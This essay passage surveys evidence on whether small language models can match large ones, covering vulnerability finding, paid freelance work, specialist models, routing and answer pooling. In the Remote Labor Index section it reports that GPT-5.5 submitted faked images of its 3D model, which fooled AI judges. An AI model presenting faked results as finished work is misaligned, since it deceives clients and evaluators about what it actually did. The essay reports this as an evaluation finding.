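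If the bias is real, it probably affects small models at least as much as large open ones, for the reason Epoch AI gives. The best small models would then lag by well over a year in everyday use. That is a guess, because nobody seems to have made the public-private comparison for small models separately.

### Finding the software flaws that Mythos found

Computer security offers a more direct test of what happens when a task gets bigger. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. If cheap open models could find the same flaws, restricting access would achieve less than it seemed to.

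Within days, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, reported that they could. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs software flaws using whichever models work best, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model. Fort has published the transcripts.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured in its announcement. He gave each model the single function that contained the flaw, with a description of what the function does and where its input comes from. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw. They included small models such as Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, but also the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1.

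The results were different for a subtler flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Even with a prompt that hinted at what to look for, only GPT-OSS-120B worked out the full problem. One other model got most of the way, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as sound.

A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20B also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the original code every time, but only GPT-OSS-120B recognised the repaired code as safe in all three runs. GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 got the repaired code wrong every time.

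This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result considerably. A program that called every function flawed would have got the same score. False alarms matter so much because flaws are rare. Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function but also 5% of the sound ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

Another security company, Semgrep, which also has a commercial interest because it sells code-scanning products, tested models without isolating the function for them. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight runs per model. For the FreeBSD flaw, only two of the 40 runs, both by GPT-5.4, named the right function as the main problem. For the OpenBSD flaw, one run did.

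Semgrep then gave the same models only the relevant function. On the FreeBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the kind of flaw in all 24 of their runs, though none gave the complete explanation Semgrep was looking for. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus had missed it in all eight earlier runs but now named at least two of its three ingredients in all eight. Gemini missed it in both tests.

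Semgrep tested no small models, so its experiment measures only the effect of how much code a model is given. Together with Fort's experiment, it suggests that the amount of code mattered more than the size of the model, at least for the simpler flaw. Small models succeeded when given one function, while some of the largest models available mostly failed when given one file. Much of what Mythos did may therefore have been finding which code to examine.

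A system around the model can do some of that searching. For a later experiment, described in *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner that runs each file through three stages. A model writes a briefing on the file, a second request uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several further rounds try to reject the findings. The file with the FreeBSD flaw has 1,653 lines. The table gives the number of correct results in three runs.

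| Model | Found the flaw | Accepted the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 |

Comparisons with the earlier tests show how much the system contributed. GPT-OSS-20B raised a false alarm on the repaired code every time when it worked alone, but never inside the scanner. GPT-5.4 named the right function in two of eight attempts when Semgrep gave it the whole file with a plain request, and in all three runs here. However, the researchers scored answers differently. Fort also wrote his prompts with this general class of flaw in mind, so the improvement would probably be smaller on an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

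Fort also ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series. The whole project cost under $100. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic checks, and Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, by hand and with coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix. The cheap model did most of the searching, but people, with help from other AI tools, judged which reports were real. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in another program.

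An outside rerun shows how much that last step matters. For *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar, who teaches a paid course on such systems, ran Fort's scanner with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Gemma 4 31B reported 30 flaws. One was a real defect, but the list didn't include the flaw that Mythos had found. GPT-OSS-20B detected that flaw but failed to confirm it, so it wasn't among the 21 that the model reported.

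Those misses were partly bad luck. In repeated runs on the file with the flaw, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20B confirmed it in 11 of 14 attempts. The false alarms were more persistent. clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checked whether outside input could reach the suspect code. This cut Gemma's reports from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 21 to 4, though someone still had to read the remaining ones. The real flaw survived the filter whenever it was among the reports.

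Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Fort did not have his models build working attacks, and he accepts that doing so may depend more on frontier models.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so people were also looking much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false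 alarms and ranks its findings better.

Small models can recognise a simple flaw when shown the code that contains it, and a well-designed system can find that code for them cheaply. They were weakest at telling a real flaw from something that resembles one. Extra stages in the system reduce this weakness but don't remove it. The evidence that small models can recognise the subtler OpenBSD flaw is poor, even when they are given the relevant code.

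### Paid work from start to finish

Most work is less tidy than looking for a flaw in a file, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to it. The test has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. To limit contamination, 230 of the projects are kept private.

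When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best result, at 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

None of these companies discloses the size of its models, and Scale AI's ranking from July lists no open-weight model, so there is no direct evidence on how a small model would do. As a very rough estimate based on the lags, a model four months behind the November frontier would score near 16%, about the July level. For a model 10 to 12 months behind, the nearest comparison is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which scored 3.75%. These estimates assume that lags are the same on long projects as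 on short questions, where they were measured, but they could well be longer. The estimates also ignore improvements in the software around the models, which a small model could use too.

Those improvements seem to have affected the results. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the July tests added a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, so the ranking doesn't compare the models alone.

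Even this index leaves out a lot of ordinary work, such as projects that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Small models therefore fall short of a standard that frontier models haven't met either.

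Long projects also lack the easy, reliable checking that made small models good at mathematics. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with AI judges, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. A developer who trained a small model on such verdicts would reward work that only looks finished.

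## When are several specialised small models a better choice than one general model?

A small model would probably fail at most whole projects, but an agent splits a project into many separate calls to a language model, and a typical call is for a simple job, such as choosing a tool or sorting a message into a category. A developer could train a small model for each of these jobs and keep a large model for the rest. This seems to work best when a job is stable, comes up very often, and follows local rules that a general model wouldn't infer. The savings can be smaller than expected, because some general models are now very cheap.

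### Nvidia's case for specialists

Nvidia's position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Peter Belcak and colleagues, argues that small models suit agents because developers already use detailed instructions to restrict a general model to one narrow task. Most of the general model's abilities go unused, so a small model fine-tuned on those instructions should be good enough. It would also cost less to run, and developers could retrain it in a few GPU hours.

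A model's output often goes to a program that fails if the format is wrong. Small models may also suit this kind of work, because they can learn to produce only the right format. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into a fixed scheme with 51 subcategories, though its lead on real data was 7.4 points. GPT-5, one of the frontier models, invented labels that weren't in the scheme.

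Belcak and colleagues describe how a developer can gradually move an agent's calls from a large model to small ones. The developer first records every call the agent makes, except those that talk to the user. After collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the developer removes private information and uses a clustering algorithm to find recurring jobs. For each job, the developer picks a small model and fine-tunes it on the recorded examples, sometimes with the large model as its teacher. The small model then takes over those calls, and the developer uses new recordings in the next round of training. Because the examples contain the large model's answers, the small model will copy its mistakes unless the developer filters the examples, for instance by keeping only calls from runs that succeeded.

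Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through screenshots. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for. They report no tests with small models in place, so the figures are informed guesses.

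Nvidia has a commercial interest in the subject, but it does not obviously benefit from this conclusion, because it sells chips both for the data centres that run large models and for personal computers. However, the paper cites two of Nvidia's own model families as part of its evidence, and it relies partly on Nvidia's software for running models to answer one objection.

Belcak and colleagues reject the objection they hear most often, that a large model always beats a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because it understands language better. They reply that scaling laws leave out fine-tuning and assume the same architecture at every size, and that small models use little enough compute to reason for longer. They add that agents break hard problems into steps too simple for broad understanding to matter. The last reply assumes that something breaks the problem down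 well, and one of their own designs uses a large model at the top.

Belcak and colleagues are less confident about economies of scale. A company that serves many customers with one general model can keep its hardware busy, while a company with its own specialist model pays for idle time and for staff. They accept that this difference may make the general model the better choice in some cases. They also concede that large models may prevail simply because of their head start, with $57 billion invested in cloud infrastructure in 2024, ten times the size of the market for the model services it hosts.

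The paper invited critiques and promised to publish them, but Nvidia's correspondence page has only one exchange, from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. The exchange hardly tests the paper's argument. In a friendly letter, Alexei Novikov suggested answering people who think reasoning models will make carefully designed agents unnecessary, and added that many financial companies can't send confidential data to an outside provider. Belcak agreed that some people see reasoning models that way, but said that small models can reason within specialised tasks too.

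### Trained specialists and prompted generalists

Tool selection is a better test, because agents do it constantly and a program can check the result. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose from 1,419 tools. The model splits a request into steps. A keyword search then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

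Training used 21,361 requests. The small models first learned from worked examples written by Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for picking the right tool and for writing plans that led the search to it. A plan's reward is the harmonic mean of two numbers. The first is the share of its steps that find a needed tool. The second is the share of needed tools that it finds, with less credit for tools lower in the search results. Suppose a request needs two tools, and a three-step plan finds one ranked first and the other ranked second. The first number is 2/3 and the second is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, so the reward is about 0.71.

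In the test, a model succeeded only if it chose exactly the right set of tools. The table gives success rates in percent. The first column covers 2,124 new requests for the tools used in training, and the others cover collections the models had not trained on. For Maverick, the table shows the best result from several ways of prompting.

| Model | ToolBench G3 | ToolBench G2 | Gorilla | CRAFT | TaskBench |
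|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained | 37.6 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 40.3 | 23.5 | 19.7 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 41.5 | 25.8 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 20.5 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 30.6 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 47.9 | 80.6 |

All three trained models beat Maverick, their teacher, on four of the five collections. They lost on the fifth, TaskBench, where requests need several tools from unfamiliar fields. Zhou and colleagues think planning such requests takes some knowledge of those fields.

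Maverick was a fairly weak baseline. It was 18 months old by the time of the study and had not been trained for the task, and even the 8-billion-parameter model without such training beat it on CRAFT. The best specialist also failed on most of the ToolBench requests, though the standard was strict. Still, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters clearly worked better here than prompting one over 200 times its size.

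In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the specialised methods in 24 published papers on language tasks with Jev, a commercial general model that takes a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev had no training on the tasks. It matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets: all 8 where the original method had not learned from the task's own labelled examples, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. Šuppa and Kopčan picked 15 of the papers because they looked hard, so Jev might do better on a typical set of tasks.

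Jev most often went wrong when a label covered more than its name suggested. In one collection of social-media posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. They gave 150 posts that label, while Jev took it literally and gave it to 85. With 500 labelled examples, fine-tuning an open 27-billion-parameter model typically closed 97% of the gap to the original methods. Using the same examples to improve the questions put to Jev closed 72%, for a median cost of $1.66. So a few hundred examples of how an organisation applies its own rules can be very valuable, even if it doesn't use them to train a specialist.

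### Sending hard cases to a larger model

A specialist doesn't have to handle every case. In a system with escalation, the small model goes first and a large model takes over the cases that look too hard:

expected cost = cost of a small call + share escalated × cost of a large call

If a call to a small model costs 1, a call to a large model costs 20, and the system escalates 15% of cases to the large model, the average cost per case is 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4, a fifth of the cost of sending every case to the large model. At these prices, the system saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of cases.

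The saving is worth little if the system escalates the wrong cases. Suppose the small model gets 85% of cases right, and the large model gets all of those right plus nine-tenths of the rest, or 98.5% in total. Escalating exactly the small model's mistakes also gets 98.5% right, while escalating a random 15% of cases gets 87% right at the same cost of 4.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured how well a system can identify hard problems and escalate them from a small model to a large one. They tested Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 GSM8K word problems. The small model answered each problem ten times, and the system escalated the problems on which its answers disagreed most. Alone, the small model solved 37.2% of the problems and the large one 48.4%. With 56% of the problems escalated, the system solved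 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when it escalated the same number at random. It beat the large model because it kept some of the small model's correct answers to problems that the large model got wrong.

If compute is proportional to parameters, generating ten answers with the small model and sending 56% of problems to the large one took 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for the large model alone. With five answers per problem, some settings used less compute than the large model and were at least as accurate. Pishehvar and colleagues also found that on artificial arithmetic problems, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations identified the small model's failures about as well as ten answers did.

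A signal that takes less compute is the probability the model gave to the tokens of a single answer. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested several signals that need no extra answers, using eight models and five tests. Pairs of models scored 2.1 to 8.2 points higher on average than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points.

These signals fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that its small models were almost completely certain of each token, whether the answer was right or wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev compared pairs of answers, and its confidence predicted its mistakes less well when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Passing uncertain answers to a larger model also helps only if that model is better at the task. In *Calibrated Evidence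 Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the small specialist scored 92.7% and Gemma 4 31B scored 87.5%, and passing on the specialist's least certain answers brought no clear gain.

A router avoids the first call by choosing a model from the request alone, which seems to be harder. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. More than half of the gap came from hard requests that few models could answer. Ten times as much training data, together with larger and better-trained routers, added only 1.24 points on average.

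Those routers mostly had to choose between general models. Routing is easier in an agent made of specialists, because its program often tracks which step it has reached and can call the right model directly. The agent still has to detect unusual cases within a step.

### Unusual inputs

Fine-tuning helps most on cases like those in the training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained models of several sizes to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, the larger models lost almost all of their advantage on familiar experiments but kept most of it on 18 new ones. A developer who tests a specialised model only on familiar cases could therefore wrongly conclude that size no longer matters.

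*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) found something similar in Italian medical texts. Fine-tuning models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters improved their results on six datasets outside the training data, but they still trailed a general model with 32 billion parameters that was given only four examples. In *RiskWebWorld* (2026), a test of agents that investigate risks in online shops, most specialised models also lost more performance than general ones when the prompt gave less guidance.

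### Running costs and upkeep

A specialist model can cost much less per call than a general one and still save little money at low volumes. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) puts the cost of extracting information from a radiology report at $0.00016 with a local specialist and $0.0024 with GPT-4o. Setting up the specialist cost about $6 in computing. A hospital with 900 reports a year would save about $2 a year, so it would recover the $6 in three years. If setup also took $500 of someone's time, the hospital would need about 220,000 reports to recover that. For most hospitals, privacy is probably a better reason to use a specialist.

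A company with heavy traffic can save enough by serving an assistant on its own hardware to pay for many staff. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a widely used assistant would cost about $200,000 a year to serve this way and about $6 million through a commercial service. The estimate leaves out engineers and on-call staff, though the paper argues that they would cost less than the saving. A company with a hundredth of the traffic and the same price ratio would save about $58,000 a year, which may not pay for one engineer.

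The hardware also has to stay busy for self-hosting to save money. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates that running one GPU continuously pays off only above 3.7 billion tokens a month if a commercial service charges $0.60 per million tokens, or 14.9 billion if it charges $0.15. Both figures are well above what the GPU could process in the paper's tests. The threshold is much lower when the commercial service is more expensive. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that one self-hosted model became cheaper than two leading commercial models at about two requests per second.

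Each additional specialised model needs its own tests, monitoring and retraining when the job changes. Cost comparisons often omit this work. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions for a banking test to each model and, in one version, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The published costs exclude developer time, and the method needs a way to tell which runs succeeded.

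### Better and cheaper general models

A specialised model can lose its lead over general models while it is still in use. Much better general models have come out since xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. The computing needed to retrain a specialist on a newer small model costs little (the radiology model's training run cost $1.17), but someone has to test the result and, if the task has changed, collect new examples. A company that rents a general model also has to test each new version, but it doesn't have to train anything. No one seems to have directly measured whether specialised or general models are improving faster on narrow tasks.

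The bigger problem may be that some general models are already cheap. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, compared 26 models on tasks from coding to office work. Gemini 3.7 Flash came within 1.6 points of Claude Opus 5, the most accurate model, at 4% of the cost. None of six commercial routers did better than choosing randomly between those two models with the same average spending. In the escalation example, where a large call costs 20 and a small call costs 1, a general model at 4% of the large model's price would cost 0.8 per call, which is less than the small model costs even before any escalation.

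A cheap general model also did well in Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is far too large for a consumer device, scored only one point lower than GPT-5.6 Luna and cost $0.32 per thousand correct answers, compared with Luna's $3.29. These prices are for models that outside companies run, so they don't apply to an organisation that has to keep its data in-house.

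## Can pooling the answers of small models beat one large model?

If one call to a large model costs as much as twenty calls to a small one, a developer can instead ask a small model the same question twenty times, or ask twenty different small models, and combine the answers. Each attempt covers the whole problem, unlike when agents divide the work. Whether this beats a single answer from the large model depends on how often the small models make the same mistakes, and on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

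### Voting and repeated attempts

Suppose 11 models choose between two options, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has the probability

P = Σ C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick which k models are right. If each model is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. So voting helps on questions that the models usually get right and hurts on the others.

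When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with 40% of the votes if the rest are split among several wrong answers. But if one wrong answer is more popular than the right one, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

Repeated attempts with a verifier need just one success. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

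1 − (1 − p)^k

A 5% chance tried 50 times gives about 92%. In a vote, an answer that turns up one time in twenty would usually lose.

### What shared errors do to both

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple model of shared errors. On a share π of questions, every model is wrong. On the rest, each model is wrong independently with probability a. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

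β = π + (1 − π)a^m

Adding models shrinks the second term but not π. Suppose each of the 11 voters is still right 70% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 20% of questions. The vote gets nearly all the other questions right, so its accuracy is about 80% instead of 92%, and adding voters cannot raise it above 80%. Repeated attempts have the same limitation. If a model solves half of the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but 50 attempts solve only about 50% of the problems.

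A vote or a router can only return an answer that some model gave, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of problems that every model gets wrong. Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 problems from MATH-500, β was 5.2%, so a perfect selector would have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. Estimating β from correlations between pairs of models gave only about 2%, so those correlations are a poor guide to what a large pool can do. However, the measured β is based on only 17 problems that all the models failed.

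Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate what pooling can achieve, because in a large enough pool some model will guess correctly. For every multiple-choice science question from GPQA, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the answer choices from 79 of these questions, every model was wrong on the same 13%.

In practice, most of the gain that a perfect selector would bring is out of reach. Chen tried four routers, and the best captured 9% of that gain, which was not clearly different from zero. Majority votes among three models averaged 10 points below the best of the three on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

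Other tests give similar results. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the medical exams of *From Small to Large*, a vote of all twelve models scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%. Even the best possible committee, chosen after seeing the results, scored only 89.4%, and no committee of the smaller models beat the best single model.

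Pooling helped a little in some cases. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best committee of five models scored 92.5% and the best single model scored 90.0%. One of the five had only 0.8 billion parameters. But the researchers picked the committee using the same questions it was scored on, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared committees selected for diversity with others of equal ability. The diverse committees gave 2.6 more right answers per 100 on GPQA, but only 0.1 more on AIME and 1.2 fewer on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

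### Averaging estimates

Numerical estimates should be a better case for pooling, since one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

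Fortuna and Bertalanič split a model's error on each question into a part common to all its answers and a part that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging removes only the varying part. If the common part makes up a share ρ of the variance, then N answers are worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For a typical model ρ was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1. Teams of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, at 30 times the cost. If the models had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

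Combining different models helped somewhat more than combining copies of one model. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of each, but it wasn't clearly better than a team of copies of the best one. None of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat the most accurate model. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even after allowing for this, they were wrong in the same direction on many of the same questions.

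When the copies read one another's answers and revised their own, their disagreement shrank by 93%, but their common error stayed the same. Copies that revised without seeing the others' answers improved at least as much. The models had to answer briefly, without extended reasoning, so longer reasoning might change the result.

In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) used frontier models instead of small ones. For each of eight estimates, they calculated four averages of 30 answers each, one from GPT-5, one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one from a pool of ten answers from each model.

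They report that pooling cut the error by up to 37 percentage points. The largest cut came on a question about the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, where a typical answer in the pool was off by 110% and the pool's average was off by 72%. But the average of Claude's 30 answers to that question was off by 41%. The pool had the lowest error on three of the eight questions.

Across all eight questions, the pool's average error was 22%, lower than the 29% of GPT-5, the best single model. Without the subway question, however, Gemini's average error was 12% and the pool's was 15%. Pooling seems useful mainly as protection for someone who doesn't know which model to trust.

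### Why a verifier matters more than numbers

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On MATH, the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But someone without the answer key has to choose one answer. The researchers tried choosing by majority vote and with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Over the same range, the share of problems the best method answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts produced rare right answers, but the methods mostly failed to pick them out.

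Coverage can also include lucky guesses. A model with 160 million parameters reached 57% coverage on MATH after 10,000 attempts. But guessing can't explain every correct answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct Llama solutions to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them.

Automatic tests can identify correct attempts at software problems, so higher coverage can mean more problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. DeepSeek's model is cheap but not small, with 236 billion parameters. The comparison also uses the benchmark's scoring tests to pick out correct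 attempts, and a developer facing a new bug usually wouldn't have those tests.

The better evidence for small models comes from comparing Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal compute. The small model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, which a program can check. The large model almost always did better on competitive programming. So the small model can do better at equal compute if it has a reasonable chance of success on each attempt and something reliable checks the results.

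A verifier that makes mistakes can cancel most of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model is right on 5% of attempts, and the verifier correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts on average 4.5 of the 5 right answers and 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 32% of the time. With a perfect verifier, 50 attempts would produce a right answer 92% of the time. With this one, the success rate stays at about 32% even if the model makes more attempts.

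In *SLMJury* (2026), the best small judge of question-and-answer tasks was right 89.55% of the time. The best panel of three judges reached 89.61%, and having judges debate made the results worse. Automatic tests also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. In a set of programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some of the supplied correct solutions.

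### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A model can also read all the answers and write a new one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the layer before. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. On this benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers with reference answers. The result suggested that open models could overtake frontier models by combining their answers.

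In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variety of models was what helped. They replaced the answers from the earlier work's six open models, all with at least 70 billion parameters, with six answers from the best of them. This method, Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for a two-layer mixture. Both combined the same number of answers, so the gain didn't come from extra attempts.

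They also tried three small specialists, in general knowledge, mathematics and code. Six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures on every test. In mathematics and code, even one answer from the right specialist beat every mixture, so pooling with weaker models was worse than not pooling. On code, for example, the best mixture scored 47.0% and one answer from the code specialist scored 49.5%.

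Mixing models can help when they are equally good. Li and colleagues started by combining 30 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a Llama model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, but adding one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. Chen found that three answers from a mix of similarly good models beat three from the best model alone by 2.7 points on average.

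### DiVE: five small models improving one program

In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) give small models a verifier and a way to build on one another's attempts. They test their system, DiVE, on 22 machine-learning competitions from the MLE-bench Lite benchmark, with tasks such as classifying images and predicting taxi fares. The models write programs, and an evaluator runs each one on practice data and scores it.

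The system keeps a shared memory, which holds the best program so far and notes on what to try next from the model that wrote it. In each round, all five models get the same prompt, and each writes a complete new program. The best of the five replaces the program in memory if it scores higher. A failure log records the latest crashes from all the models, with the idea behind each program and the error message, so that the models can avoid repeating each other's mistakes. After 200 rounds, performance on a separate test set determines the final score.

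For comparison, each member ran alone, as did two larger models. These runs had the same starting program, memory and failure log, and also lasted 200 rounds. The table gives averages per competition.

| Run | Programs written | Programs that ran | Test error removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five small models | 1,000 | 38% | 38.1% | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 200 | 27% | 27.6% | $0.41 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 200 | 70% | 13.7% | $0.25 |
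| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 39% | 8.3% | $0.39 |
| Ministral 8B | 200 | 8% | 7.8% | $0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 200 | 69% | 3.5% | $0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 200 | 66% | 12.4% | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 200 | 82% | 41.4% | $1.90 |

In the median competition, the group's final program had 16.7% less error than Llama 3.3 70B's and 7.1% more than Qwen 3.5 122B's, at 75% of Qwen's cost. Of the 21 competitions with comparable scores, the group beat Llama in 19 and Qwen in five.

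The models did build on one another's work, and 59% of improvements started from another member's program. Ministral's programs rarely ran, but it contributed 21% of the total gain. In a competition to identify plants from their leaves, it replaced Granite's method with a combination of several models. This was the largest improvement in that run, and the other members then tuned the combination. The final program was better than those from both larger models.

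The win over Llama 3.3 70B is less impressive than it sounds, because that model did no better than Llama 3.1 8B in the typical competition. Beating it didn't require a group either, since Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer small model, removed more than twice as much error on its own, for less money.

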